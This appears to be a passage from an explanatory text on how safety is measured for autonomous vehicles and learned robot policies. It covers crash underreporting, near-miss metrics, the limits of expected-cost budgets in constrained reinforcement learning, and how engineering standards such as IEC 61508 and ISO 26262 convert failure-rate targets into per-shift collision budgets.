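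Human records remain incomplete in the broadest of these categories. NHTSA estimates that police reports miss about 32% of injury crashes and about 60% of crashes that only damage property. If u is the share of crashes missing from the records, the correction is

true rate = recorded rate / (1 − u).

Suppose police records show 2.0 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a driverless fleet has 2.5, so the fleet looks worse. If police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes (u = 0.32), the human rate rises to about 2.9 and the fleet looks better. The estimate of u comes largely from a telephone survey, so it depends on people's memories. If the true share were 15%, the human rate would be about 2.35 and the fleet would look worse again. The fleet's own figure may also be too low, since a passenger who notices neck pain the next day may not tell the company.

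Crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury need less correction for underreporting, because people usually report them to the police. But they are much less common, so a fleet has to drive further before its crash rate is statistically meaningful.

Differences in how crashes are counted and which roads are included can also distort the comparison. If human drivers have 100 two-car crashes in 100 million miles of driving, that is one crash per million miles but two crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate normally counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that current data reflect limited operating conditions. A fleet that stays on city streets should not be compared with a human average that includes freeways, where crashes per mile are less frequent.

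### Near misses

Serious crashes are too rare to tell a development team whether last month's software was safer than this month's, so engineers also count near misses. A common measure is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present course and speed:

TTC = distance between them / speed at which the distance is shrinking.

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. An analyst might count a near miss whenever TTC falls below 1.5 seconds. But TTC does not reflect how hard the impact would be. A car 3 metres from a wall and rolling towards it at 1.5 metres per second also has a TTC of 2 seconds, although it would hit the wall at walking pace.

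Some evidence links near misses to crashes among human drivers. In the early 2000s, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors and followed their drivers for about a year. They used sensor readings, including time to collision, to find candidate events, then watched the video. They recorded 761 near-crashes and fewer than 100 crashes, and drivers who had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. This supports using near misses as a rough guide to which people drive dangerously, but it doesn't show how many near misses correspond to one crash for an automated car, which reacts at a different speed and makes different mistakes.

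California's hard-braking reports are a simpler near-miss measure. A company must report an event during testing if the car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. At 5 metres per second squared, losing that much speed takes 0.6 seconds. The California DMV says it raised the threshold during drafting because the original could have over-reported benign manoeuvres and misled the public. It limited the rule to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, so a company does not have to file a braking report when a test car brakes hard for a child on a 25-mile-per-hour street.

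Each report must give the distance to the object that triggered the braking and the speed at which the car was approaching it, so the department can calculate TTC. Braking for an object 15 metres away at a closing speed of 10 metres per second is a close call, with a TTC of 1.5 seconds. At 60 metres, the TTC is 6 seconds and the same braking may be an overreaction. A company can also report that the system recognised no object, in which case TTC can't be calculated. Braking for nothing can still hurt people, as some of the Transdev drivers found. The department dropped a proposal to require an account of what led to each braking event, because companies would have had to review the data by hand.

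Both measures miss dangers that the car fails to detect. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian doesn't brake, so it records no hard braking before the crash, and the company can't calculate TTC from the car's sensor data if the pedestrian isn't in it. Training the system to have fewer near misses can also weaken the link between near misses and crashes. For instance, a car could brake hard less often by ignoring obstacles it detects with low confidence.

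### When a count can stand in for harm

We can write the relationship between a counted event and the harm it represents as

harm per mile = events per mile × harm per event + harm per mile without a counted event.

A budget by itself limits only the number of counted events per mile. It also limits harm if the harm per event is known and stable and uncounted events cause little harm.

Suppose a fleet has 50 hard-braking events per 100,000 miles, and one in 1,000 injures someone. That gives 0.05 injuries per 100,000 miles. An update then halves hard braking by ignoring obstacles the system is unsure about, but some of those obstacles are real, and hitting them adds 0.05 injuries per 100,000 miles. The update would count as an improvement under a budget on hard braking, even though it raises total injuries from 0.05 to 0.075 per 100,000 miles.

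Disengagements do badly on this test because the harm per event depends on the driver's instructions and the choice of route. Airbag deployments do much better because an airbag usually deploys only in a forceful impact, and people outside the company can often check whether it did. Immobilisations fall in between. Most stuck cars only delay traffic, but one could hold up an ambulance, so California's form records whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. With those details, a regulator could set a separate, stricter limit for the dangerous cases.

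A list of well-chosen events can still be incomplete. In November 2026 the department banned Waymo from California's freeways because, as Land Line reports, its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A car can do that without crashing, braking hard or getting stuck, so unless a police officer sees it and issues a notice, the incident may not appear in any of the routine reports. The department did not need any count to exceed a limit before it acted. It called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while it investigates.

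## What an expected-cost budget promises and what it does not

Once the operator has defined what counts as a collision, a budget of 0.06 per shift limits the average number of collisions over all the shifts the robot might work. A reader could easily mistake this for a stronger limit, such as one on each shift or on the risk to each worker.

### What follows about a single episode

The Safety Gym budget allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. A robot that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets it. So does a robot that takes no unsafe steps in 39 of every 40 episodes and is unsafe at all 1,000 steps in the other, because 1,000 / 40 = 25. If each episode were one passenger's trip, one in 40 of the second robot's passengers would have a trip that was unsafe from start to finish.

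Lagrangian training treats the two robots alike. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the multiplier responds only to the gap between the mean cost and the budget, so it makes the same correction however the cost is spread across episodes.

The most that a budget implies about one episode comes from Markov's inequality. If C is an episode's total cost and a is any positive level of cost, then

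P(C ≥ a) ≤ d / a.

If a share p of episodes each cost at least a, those episodes alone add at least p·a to the average cost. Costs are never negative, so the other episodes cannot bring the average below p·a. If the average is within the budget d, p·a cannot exceed d.

With d = 25, at most a quarter of episodes can reach a cost of 100, and at most 2.5% can reach 1,000. The second robot reaches the 2.5% limit exactly, so no tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the robot. The inequality is almost useless for estimating how often a trip goes over 25, which is what a passenger would probably ask. A robot with 26 unsafe steps in 96% of episodes and none in the others averages 24.96, so it complies with the budget.

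Smaller budgets give stronger guarantees. With a budget of 0.06 collisions per shift, at most 6% of shifts can include any collision, and at most 0.6% can include ten or more. Similarly, Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode is no higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget well below one therefore limits the share of episodes with any unsafe step, while a budget of 25 allows unsafe steps in every episode.

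Tetteh and Fleming looked for uneven costs in trained agents by running each finished policy for 100 episodes on simulated courses with a cost budget of 25. On the easiest navigation task, an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On a task that involved pushing a box, another algorithm averaged 20 overall and 204 in its worst tenth of episodes.

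In these cases an acceptable average clearly hides bad episodes, but they are a minority of the results. The main comparison has nine pairings of an algorithm with a navigation task, and only CPO's met the budget even on average. The other eight had mean costs between 47 and 87. CPO also hardly did the task, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25. So the experiment mostly shows that standard algorithms miss expected-cost budgets on hard courses.

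### Shifts that run above the budget by design

The warehouse operator's best mixture uses the medium policy for half the shifts. On those shifts the robot averages 0.10 collisions, two thirds more than the budget allows. Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised policies with problems that have several constraints, but the warehouse problem has only one.

The budget doesn't limit how dangerous the worse part of a mixture can be. A robot that runs fast on one shift in twelve and slow on the rest also averages 0.06 collisions per shift, but it averages 0.50 on the fast shifts, more than eight times the budget. Warehouse workers may also not share the shifts equally. If the rota always gives one team the medium shifts, that team is exposed to an average of 0.10 collisions per shift, while its colleagues are exposed to 0.02.

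An operator can rule this out by requiring a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) formulate their problem with this requirement in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*. In the warehouse, the requirement leaves only the slow policy.

### Small numbers and large fleets

A robot that works two shifts a day works 730 shifts a year, so a budget of 0.06 collisions per shift permits about 44 collisions a year. A fleet of 200 such robots may have 8,760 collisions a year, or 24 a day, while every robot stays within its budget. If the operator buys another 200, the permitted total doubles.

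The chance of at least one collision also grows with exposure. If each shift independently has a probability p of a collision, the chance of at least one in n shifts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an event has probability p in each shift and shifts are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n shifts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.06, that chance reaches 71% after ten days of two shifts. Texas State University's *What's a 100-year flood?* says that a house in a "100-year" flood plain has at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year but at least a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage, which the same formula explains.

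A fleet can also meet an average budget while exposing some people to much more risk than others. Suppose 180 of the 200 robots work in wide aisles and average 0.02 collisions each per shift, while 20 work in a crowded packing area and average 0.42. The fleet average is (180 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.42)/200 = 0.06. The packing area has a tenth of the robots but 70% of the collisions, and its collision rate is seven times the budget. Giving each area its own budget would fix this. For similar reasons, regulators of other hazards often limit the risk to an individual separately from the risk to society as a whole.

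### Discounted costs and unfamiliar conditions

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a common choice, an unsafe step at the start of an episode counts as 1, and one 500 steps later counts as less than 0.01. A robot could be safe for the first 138 steps of a 1,000-step episode and unsafe for the remaining 862, and its discounted cost would still be just under 25.

Discounting also distorts limits on catastrophic failure. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a cost of 1 for entering a failure state, which makes the expected cost "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a robot that crashes 300 steps into every episode has a discounted cost of 0.049, so it would pass a 5% limit intended for the probability of failure.

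Tetteh and Fleming report that the algorithms they tested learn from discounted costs, but that their tests add up undiscounted costs. An inspector should ask whether the budget applies to discounted or undiscounted costs.

The average also depends on the conditions under which it is measured. If a robot averages 0.06 collisions per ordinary shift and 0.30 per shift in the holiday rush, and the rush makes up a tenth of the year's shifts, the yearly average is 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.084. A test that left out the rush would have measured 0.06 and passed the robot. The difference may not show in the robot's output. When Tetteh and Fleming increased the number of hazards on one course from one to four to eight, with a single training run for each, the return stayed near 27 while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177.

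Wachi and colleagues note that algorithms for cumulative budgets usually aim for safety only after training has converged. A robot that keeps learning while it works may never reach that point.

### Three stronger requirements

An operator who wants a stronger guarantee can limit how often high-cost episodes occur (a chance constraint), the average cost of the costliest episodes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR), or the cost of every episode.

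If F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed, the CVaR of the worst share α is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

To estimate it for α = 0.1 from 100 test episodes, an engineer sorts them by cost and averages the ten most costly.

An invented policy shows how the requirements differ. Out of every 100 episodes, 90 cost 10, eight cost 50 and two cost 500.

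| Requirement | Formula | Result for this policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | 23 | Yes |
| Chance constraint | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes, just |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | CVaR_0.1(C) ≤ 25 | 140 | No |
| Every episode | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Worst episode costs 500 | No |

The chance constraint does not account for how far an episode exceeds the limit. If the two worst episodes cost 1,000 each, the fraction over the limit would still be 0.10. A robot could be unsafe at every step in a tenth of its episodes and still satisfy the chance constraint, even though its mean cost would be 100, four times the expected-cost budget. An operator who adopts a chance constraint should probably keep the expected-cost budget as well.

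The CVaR limit in the table is stricter than both the expected-cost budget and the chance constraint. A policy that meets it also meets the expected-cost budget, because the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. The policy also meets the chance constraint, because if more than a tenth of episodes had costs over 25, the average of the worst tenth would be over 25 too.

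But for rare harms, the CVaR of the worst tenth of shifts gives no information beyond the average. A robot that has one collision in 6% of its shifts and a robot that has ten collisions in 0.6% of its shifts both average 0.06 collisions per shift. The worst tenth of shifts contains all the collisions in both cases, so CVaR_0.1 is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 for both. To tell the robots apart, the operator would have to look at a much smaller share of shifts, such as the worst 0.6%, where CVaR is 1 for the first robot and 10 for the second.

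Researchers also use the name CVaR for different quantities. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes a CVaR constraint that caps the average amount by which episodes exceed the cost limit, counting episodes within the limit as zero. For the policy in the table, that amount is (8 × 25 + 2 × 475)/100 = 11.5, rather than 140.

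A method's description doesn't always make clear what the method limits. *BCPPO* (2026) describes its training method as "tail-risk-aware", but the method still controls the mean cost. It adds a penalty where its cost estimates disagree with each other, but doesn't treat that disagreement as a probability of a bad episode. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) does use CVaR in training, but Tetteh and Fleming note that the paper's main results give only the mean cost per episode.

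### Keeping every episode within the limit

To keep every episode under a cumulative limit, a robot has to track how much of that limit it has used. After 24 unsafe steps, it must be far more careful than after none, even in identical surroundings. Jiang and colleagues therefore add the cost so far to the policy's input. They also subtract a penalty of λ times an episode's total cost, but only if the episode exceeds the limit.

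A large enough penalty of this kind guarantees a chance constraint. Let R_free be the highest average reward with no safety requirement, and R_strict the highest for a policy that never exceeds the limit. The strict policy pays no penalty, so the best policy under the penalty must score at least R_strict. Its reward before the penalty can't be more than R_free, so its average penalty is at most R_free − R_strict. Each episode over the limit d pays more than λ·d, which gives

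P(C > d) ≤ (R_free − R_strict) / (λ·d).

If the two rewards are 60 and 40, and d is 25, a penalty of 16 per unit of cost keeps the probability at or below 20/400, or 5%. A fixed penalty weight can thus enforce a safety requirement if the designer can estimate both rewards and training finds the best policy. The weight may be much larger than necessary, however.

A limit on every episode is realistic mainly for quantities that the machine controls directly. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot's motor torque, a drone's altitude and the dose of a drug. A warehouse robot can't guarantee zero collisions in every shift, because a forklift may back into it.

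### What the stronger requirements cost

According to Wachi and colleagues, requirements that must hold with probability one usually make a system safer but lower its reward. The size of the loss varies greatly between tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming trained a policy with no violations in the test episodes and an average return of 2,868. An ordinary Lagrangian method had a return of 3,255, but its mean cost was 308 and its worst tenth averaged 597. The safe policy's return was about 12% lower, though this figure is very rough because the Lagrangian returns varied so much between runs. On Ant, a four-legged runner, the ordinary method's worst tenth averaged a cost of only 6.1, so a CVaR limit of 25 would not have reduced its return.

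The results were much worse in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including one that showed the policy its remaining budget. As they tightened the constraints on the easiest course, the robots stopped doing the task and the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy's worst episodes can be controlled when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. All the HalfCheetah test episodes were safe, with a median return of 2,931, while only 7% were safe in one of the navigation tasks. The explanation is plausible, but all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures were in navigation tasks, so something else about navigation could be responsible. Most of the results also rest on three training runs.

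The stronger requirements also need more data. Tetteh and Fleming had 100 episodes, which left ten for estimating the worst tenth and would have left one for the worst hundredth. Checking a chance constraint only requires recording whether each episode exceeded the budget, but if at most one episode in 1,000 may exceed it, the check takes thousands of episodes. If the limit applies to every episode, one violation shows that the system fails the requirement, but testing can't prove that it will always meet it.

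A limit on every trip, such as "no trip will have more than 25 unsafe steps", is the easiest requirement to explain but the hardest to prove. A chance constraint, such as "no more than one trip in ten will have more than 25 unsafe steps", takes a little more effort to understand. CVaR, an average over part of a distribution, is probably the hardest to explain in a public notice.

### How people read a percentage

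Ordinary readers also have trouble with much simpler numbers. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey that asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. They could choose rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, where the most popular answer in each city was 30% of the time. Several people, asked to explain the forecast in their own words, said it meant that three out of ten forecasters expect rain.

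Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute misunderstandings of percentages to a missing reference class, the set of cases to which the percentage applies. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

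It is less clear how many people misread such numbers and how much this matters. In the rain survey, people who chose different meanings would take an umbrella at similar probabilities, between 51% and 56% on average. A 1980 study offered longer and more careful answers to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students. Only 3% chose the share of time and 3% the share of the area. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, studied 1,337 people and found that most in both the UK and the US misinterpreted the forecast. They suspected that the percentage format contributed to this, as well as the missing reference class. Juanchich and Sirota (2019), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, argued that the wording of the survey question affects the answers.

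A cost budget can also be read in different ways. The Safety Gym limit allows the robot to be unsafe on 2.5% of steps on average. One reader may think that each trip is unsafe for 2.5% of the time, and another that one trip in 40 is unsafe throughout. A forecaster could correct a similar disagreement about rain because the forecast has one intended meaning, but both of these robots comply with the budget. The operator has to add a requirement to rule either one out.

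Turning the rate into an interval creates a different misunderstanding. In EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, the hydrologist Richard Vogel says that people often mistake such intervals for absolutes when they are averages. *Expressing flood likelihood* reports two experiments in which participants saw either an interval or a probability and researchers varied how recently a flood had happened. Participants who saw the interval showed a "flood is due" effect, judging a flood less likely just after one had occurred and more likely after a long gap. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) describes a similar belief in Kerr County, Texas, where residents took a devastating flood to mean "that will never happen again".

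A supervisor who reads "one collision every 17 shifts" could relax after a collision for the same reason. "Six collisions per 100 shifts" gives the same rate without suggesting a schedule. These studies are about weather and floods, so they don't show how many people would misread a robot's budget, but using the better wording takes no extra effort.

### A budget in one sentence

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a plain statement of what a percentage refers to and what it does not. The warehouse operator could do this as follows:

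*Each year, in live operation including the holiday rush, the robots must average no more than 6 collisions per 100 shifts in every area and every driving mode, counting all collisions equally, with more than one collision in at most 1 shift in 500, and no more than 8,760 collisions in total.*

"Live operation including the holiday rush" prevents the operator from relying on a quiet test, and "counting all collisions equally" rules out discounting. The limit for every area protects the packers, as long as workers mostly stay in one area. The limit for every driving mode rules out the medium policy. An operator who wants the mixture's six extra deliveries would have to remove that limit and publish the rate for each mode.

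The limit on shifts with more than one collision allows for the few that would occur by chance, but not for clustered collisions. If collisions occurred independently at exactly the budgeted rate, about one shift in 580 would have two or more. A robot with the same average rate whose collisions all came in groups of ten would have such a shift about once in 167 and would exceed the limit.

The sentence doesn't specify how sure the operator must be that the robots comply. Belzner and Wirsing include this in the requirement by setting both a minimum probability that an episode has no violation and a minimum confidence that the policy achieves that probability.

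The yearly total is the only part that gets stricter as the operator adds robots. With 200 robots, it matches the rate of 6 per 100 shifts. With 300, it allows only 4 per 100 shifts.

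## Turning failure-rate targets from engineering standards into budgets per episode

The warehouse operator's budget of six collisions per 100 shifts has so far been an invented number. To justify a real one, the operator could start from engineering standards, which have for decades limited dangerous failures in equipment such as emergency valves and aircraft controls. Many of these limits are rates per hour. Converting one into a budget per shift takes simple arithmetic, but the operator also has to estimate what fraction of collisions injure someone, because the standards don't include that figure.

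### Failure on demand and failure per hour

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety equipment. It applies to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high. A dangerous failure prevents the function from operating when it should. The standard grades functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (least demanding) to SIL 4 (most demanding).

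For safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as shutting down a pipeline when the pressure rises, IEC 61508 uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). For functions that act more often or all the time, such as a car's power steering, it uses the average number of dangerous failures per hour. The table's on-demand bands come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and its hourly bands come from the equipment maker Schneider Electric. The last column multiplies the hourly rate by eight.

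| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

For a function that rarely acts, the risk also depends on how often something else goes wrong first. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces IEC text, gives the relation as

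hazard rate = demand rate × PFDavg.

If the pressure gets too high once every ten years and the shutdown has a PFDavg of 0.005, the pipeline will reach a dangerous pressure without protection once every 2,000 years on average. The formula holds only if the shutdown is sufficiently independent of the equipment that creates the demand. If the same power cut can both raise the pressure and disable the shutdown, the true hazard rate is higher.

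For a function that acts often, the hazard rate does not depend on the demand rate. If the pressure rose too high every day, an accident would follow within about a day of the shutdown failing, so the hazard rate is the rate of dangerous failures.

Some SILs are chosen without starting from a tolerable accident rate. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of IEC 61508 about choosing a SIL, includes both a quantitative method and methods based on broad categories of severity and likelihood. An operator who inherits a SIL chosen from a category chart can look up its failure rate in the table, but may not be able to find out what injury rate anyone considered tolerable.

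### What aviation and car standards quantify

Under European and US civil aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane, such as a loss of control that would probably kill most people on board, should have an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

According to the European guidance, there was historically about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. That figure limits a single failure condition, not the aeroplane's accident rate. Applying it to a whole learned driving system would require a rate 100 times lower than the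 target for all of an aeroplane's systems together.

The main car standard, ISO 26262, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious, by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. For random hardware failures, such as a memory chip corrupting a value, the usual targets are below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL C. The standard also sets targets for the proportion of hardware faults that safety mechanisms must cover. For software mistakes, it sets out development methods but no failure rate. It doesn't limit crashes per hour either, so a carmaker can't derive a crash budget for a learned driving policy from an ASIL.

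### From injuries per hour to collisions per shift

A budget has to start from harm. Let H be the tolerable number of serious injuries per hour of operation, q the chance that a collision causes a serious injury, T the hours in an episode and s the share of H that the operator allots to this function. The budget is then

d = (H / q) × T × s.

Dividing H by q turns injuries per hour into collisions per hour. Multiplying by T gives collisions per episode, and multiplying by s reserves part of the injury target for other causes.

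Suppose the operator of the warehouse robot has a target of 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour, one collision in 1,000 causes a serious injury, and driving is the only way the robot can hurt anyone, so s is 1. The target allows 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³ = 0.001 collisions per hour, or 0.008 per eight-hour shift. None of the three policies meets this, since even the slow one averages 0.02 per shift. The original budget of 0.06 per shift would allow 7.5 times the target rate of serious injuries.

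The operator could look for a safer policy or make collisions less harmful. If a soft bumper cuts the chance of serious injury to one in 10,000 collisions, the budget rises to 0.08 collisions per shift. The slow policy then meets the budget, but the operator can make more deliveries by running the medium policy on three quarters of the shifts and the slow policy on the rest, which averages 0.08 collisions and 49 deliveries per shift.

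A worker who saw only the budgets might think the operator had become ten times more careless, although the permitted rate of serious injury is the same. The bumper may not make scraped shelves or bruised shins any less likely, so the operator would need separate budgets for those. The same conversion works for any tolerable rate per hour, including the EU's fatality criterion for automated vehicles.

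The share of the target allotted to collisions can matter as much as the bumper. If the robot can also injure people by dropping its load, the operator might reserve half of the target for that. The collision budget then falls to 0.04, and the best mixture is three quarters slow and one quarter medium, with 43 deliveries. Similar arithmetic applies within a single safety function. Schneider Electric explains that engineers add the failure rates of all the components in a chain and compare the total with the limit for the SIL. If the sensor uses most of that limit, little is left for the controller and the brakes.

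The least certain number in the conversion is usually q. If the operator's estimate of one injury per 1,000 collisions comes from three serious injuries in 3,000 collisions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Without the bumper, the budget could then be from about 0.003 to 0.04. The slow policy, at 0.02, meets the largest budget in that range but not the smallest. A fleet of 200 robots that averages 0.1 collisions per shift and works two shifts a day would need 75 days to have 3,000 collisions, and a cautious operator would not want to collect the data that way. Estimates from other warehouses could help if their robots have a similar weight and speed.

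### How benchmark budgets compare

The Safety Gym limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode is far looser than these targets. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, an episode would take 100 seconds and the limit would allow 900 unsafe steps per hour. The weakest SIL requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, a limit 90 million times lower.

But an unsafe step and a dangerous failure are different units. A robot that enters a danger zone has not necessarily hit anyone, while a dangerous failure in a braking system may put someone's life at risk. To compare the benchmark with the target of 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour, we would need to know the chance that an unsafe step causes a serious injury. At 900 unsafe steps per hour, the robot would meet the target only if no more than one in 900 million caused a serious injury. Nobody can estimate that chance for a robot in a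 simulated environment.

The difference in scale still matters for training, because a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier according to the collisions it observes. With a budget of 0.008 collisions per shift, a policy exactly on budget would have no collisions in about 45% of batches of 100 shifts, so the multiplier would often fall even though the policy's true collision rate was not below budget. With a budget of 8 × 10⁻⁷, the lower end of the SIL 2 band, a policy on budget would have one collision in every 12,500 batches on average. The multiplier would stay at or near zero for nearly all of training, so collisions would carry almost no penalty.

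A designer can train on near misses instead of collisions, such as passing within half a metre of a person. The conversion then requires the probability that a close pass causes an injury. That probability is smaller and harder to estimate than the probability that a collision does, and training may change it. Proving a very low rate by testing is a separate problem, whichever event the designer uses.

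### Random and systematic failure

Engineers can calculate a shutdown's failure rate before it ever fails because they know how its parts fail. The 61508 Association works through an example with three pressure transmitters, duplicated electronics and two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. Each valve assembly has about 2.1 dangerous failures per million hours that go unnoticed until the yearly test. A failure stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that a single valve has failed when needed is roughly

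2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0092.

If the two valves failed independently, the chance that both had failed would be about 0.0001. The 61508 Association gets 0.00105 because it assumes that 10% of valve failures have a common cause that disables both. The whole shutdown has a PFDavg of 0.00129, which rises to 0.00339 under more pessimistic assumptions about common causes and about faults that the yearly test misses. Both figures are in the SIL 2 band, but even in this standard calculation, the assumptions alone change the result by a factor of 2.6.

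Random hardware failures come from wear and chance defects. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or operating procedures, and happens whenever that cause is present. Only a change to the design or procedures removes it. The definition of systematic failure comes from IEC 61508 and also appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety equipment. India adopted that report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

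A learned policy's mistakes are mostly systematic. Suppose the robot fails to recognise a worker who is kneeling in a reflective vest. Its network doesn't wear out, and replacing the computer makes no difference, because the new one will make the same mistake. The collision rate depends on how often the robot meets each kind of situation:

collisions per hour = sum over situations of (times the situation arises per hour × chance of a collision each time).

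If the robot meets a kneeling worker in a reflective vest once every 1,000 hours, always hits that person and makes no other mistakes, it has 0.008 collisions per shift and just meets the budget. Suppose the warehouse then gives everyone a reflective vest, and the robot meets such a worker once every 50 hours. The rate rises to 0.16, or 20 times the budget, although the robot hasn't changed. TR 5469 calls a change in the inputs "data drift". It also describes "concept drift", in which the right response changes. For example, a safe distance learned for a slow machine is too short once the machine runs faster.

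A second copy of the policy doesn't help the way a second valve does, because two copies of one network make the same mistake on the same input, so all their failures have a common cause. TR 5469 suggests using networks that differ in their training data, sensors or development teams, but the designer still has to show that they don't fail together. A fleet has the same weakness. Valves in 200 warehouses would fail at different times, but if all 200 warehouses change their vests on the same Monday, every robot becomes dangerous at once.

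Retraining can also upset how an operator has divided the tolerable risk among hazards. In conventional software, engineers can usually test the protection against each hazard separately. With a neural network, training the robot to recognise kneeling workers may change how it behaves around forklifts. After each retraining, the operator would have to measure every kind of collision again, even if only one had used up its share.

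### What a SIL requires besides a rate

A robot with a measured rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per shift would not have earned SIL 2 on that rate alone. IEC 61508 also limits a function's SIL according to how many faults its hardware can tolerate and what proportion of failures are safe or detectable. It requires stricter specification, review and testing at higher SILs. Engineers can't look up a failure rate for design mistakes as they can for valves, so the standard relies on a careful development process to keep such mistakes rare.

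That process is a poor fit for learned systems. A reviewer can check conventional software against a written specification, but in machine learning the training data largely takes the place of one. A cost budget restores part of the specification by defining an acceptable result, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do when it meets a kneeling worker, so a reviewer has nothing to check that behaviour against.

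Failure rates can still be useful for learned systems. Where a developer can't prove that an AI function is safe, TR 5469 supports deriving the function's acceptable failure rate from the goal for the whole system, as the conversion above does. The developer then tests the function statistically, which gives a confidence interval rather than a guaranteed maximum and assumes that the test conditions are similar to those in use. TR 5469 describes this extension of statistical methods from hardware to AI as "relatively novel".

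It also recommends adding extra examples of rare but dangerous situations to the data. A tester who does this has to correct for how often those situations really occur before comparing the result with a budget. If the kneeling worker appears once per hour in the test and once per 1,000 hours in the warehouse, one collision per test hour corresponds to 0.001 collisions per working hour.

### Standards for learned components in 2026

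A robot may hit a worker because its network didn't recognise her, even though none of its parts is broken. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard. ISO 26262 deals with hardware faults and software failures, while ISO 21448 deals with designs that aren't good enough for the situations they meet, including those where a machine-learning model is uncertain (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026, *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*). ISO 21448 requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and targets for testing, but lets them choose the numbers. A budget derived from a tolerable injury rate could serve as one of those targets.

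ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements these two standards for vehicles with AI components. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full standard. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), developers assign AI-related safety requirements to the AI system as a whole, but still assess any conventional software inside it under ISO 26262. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* as a project for a full International Standard. It will set general requirements for AI safety, and later parts will cover the details for methods such as machine learning.

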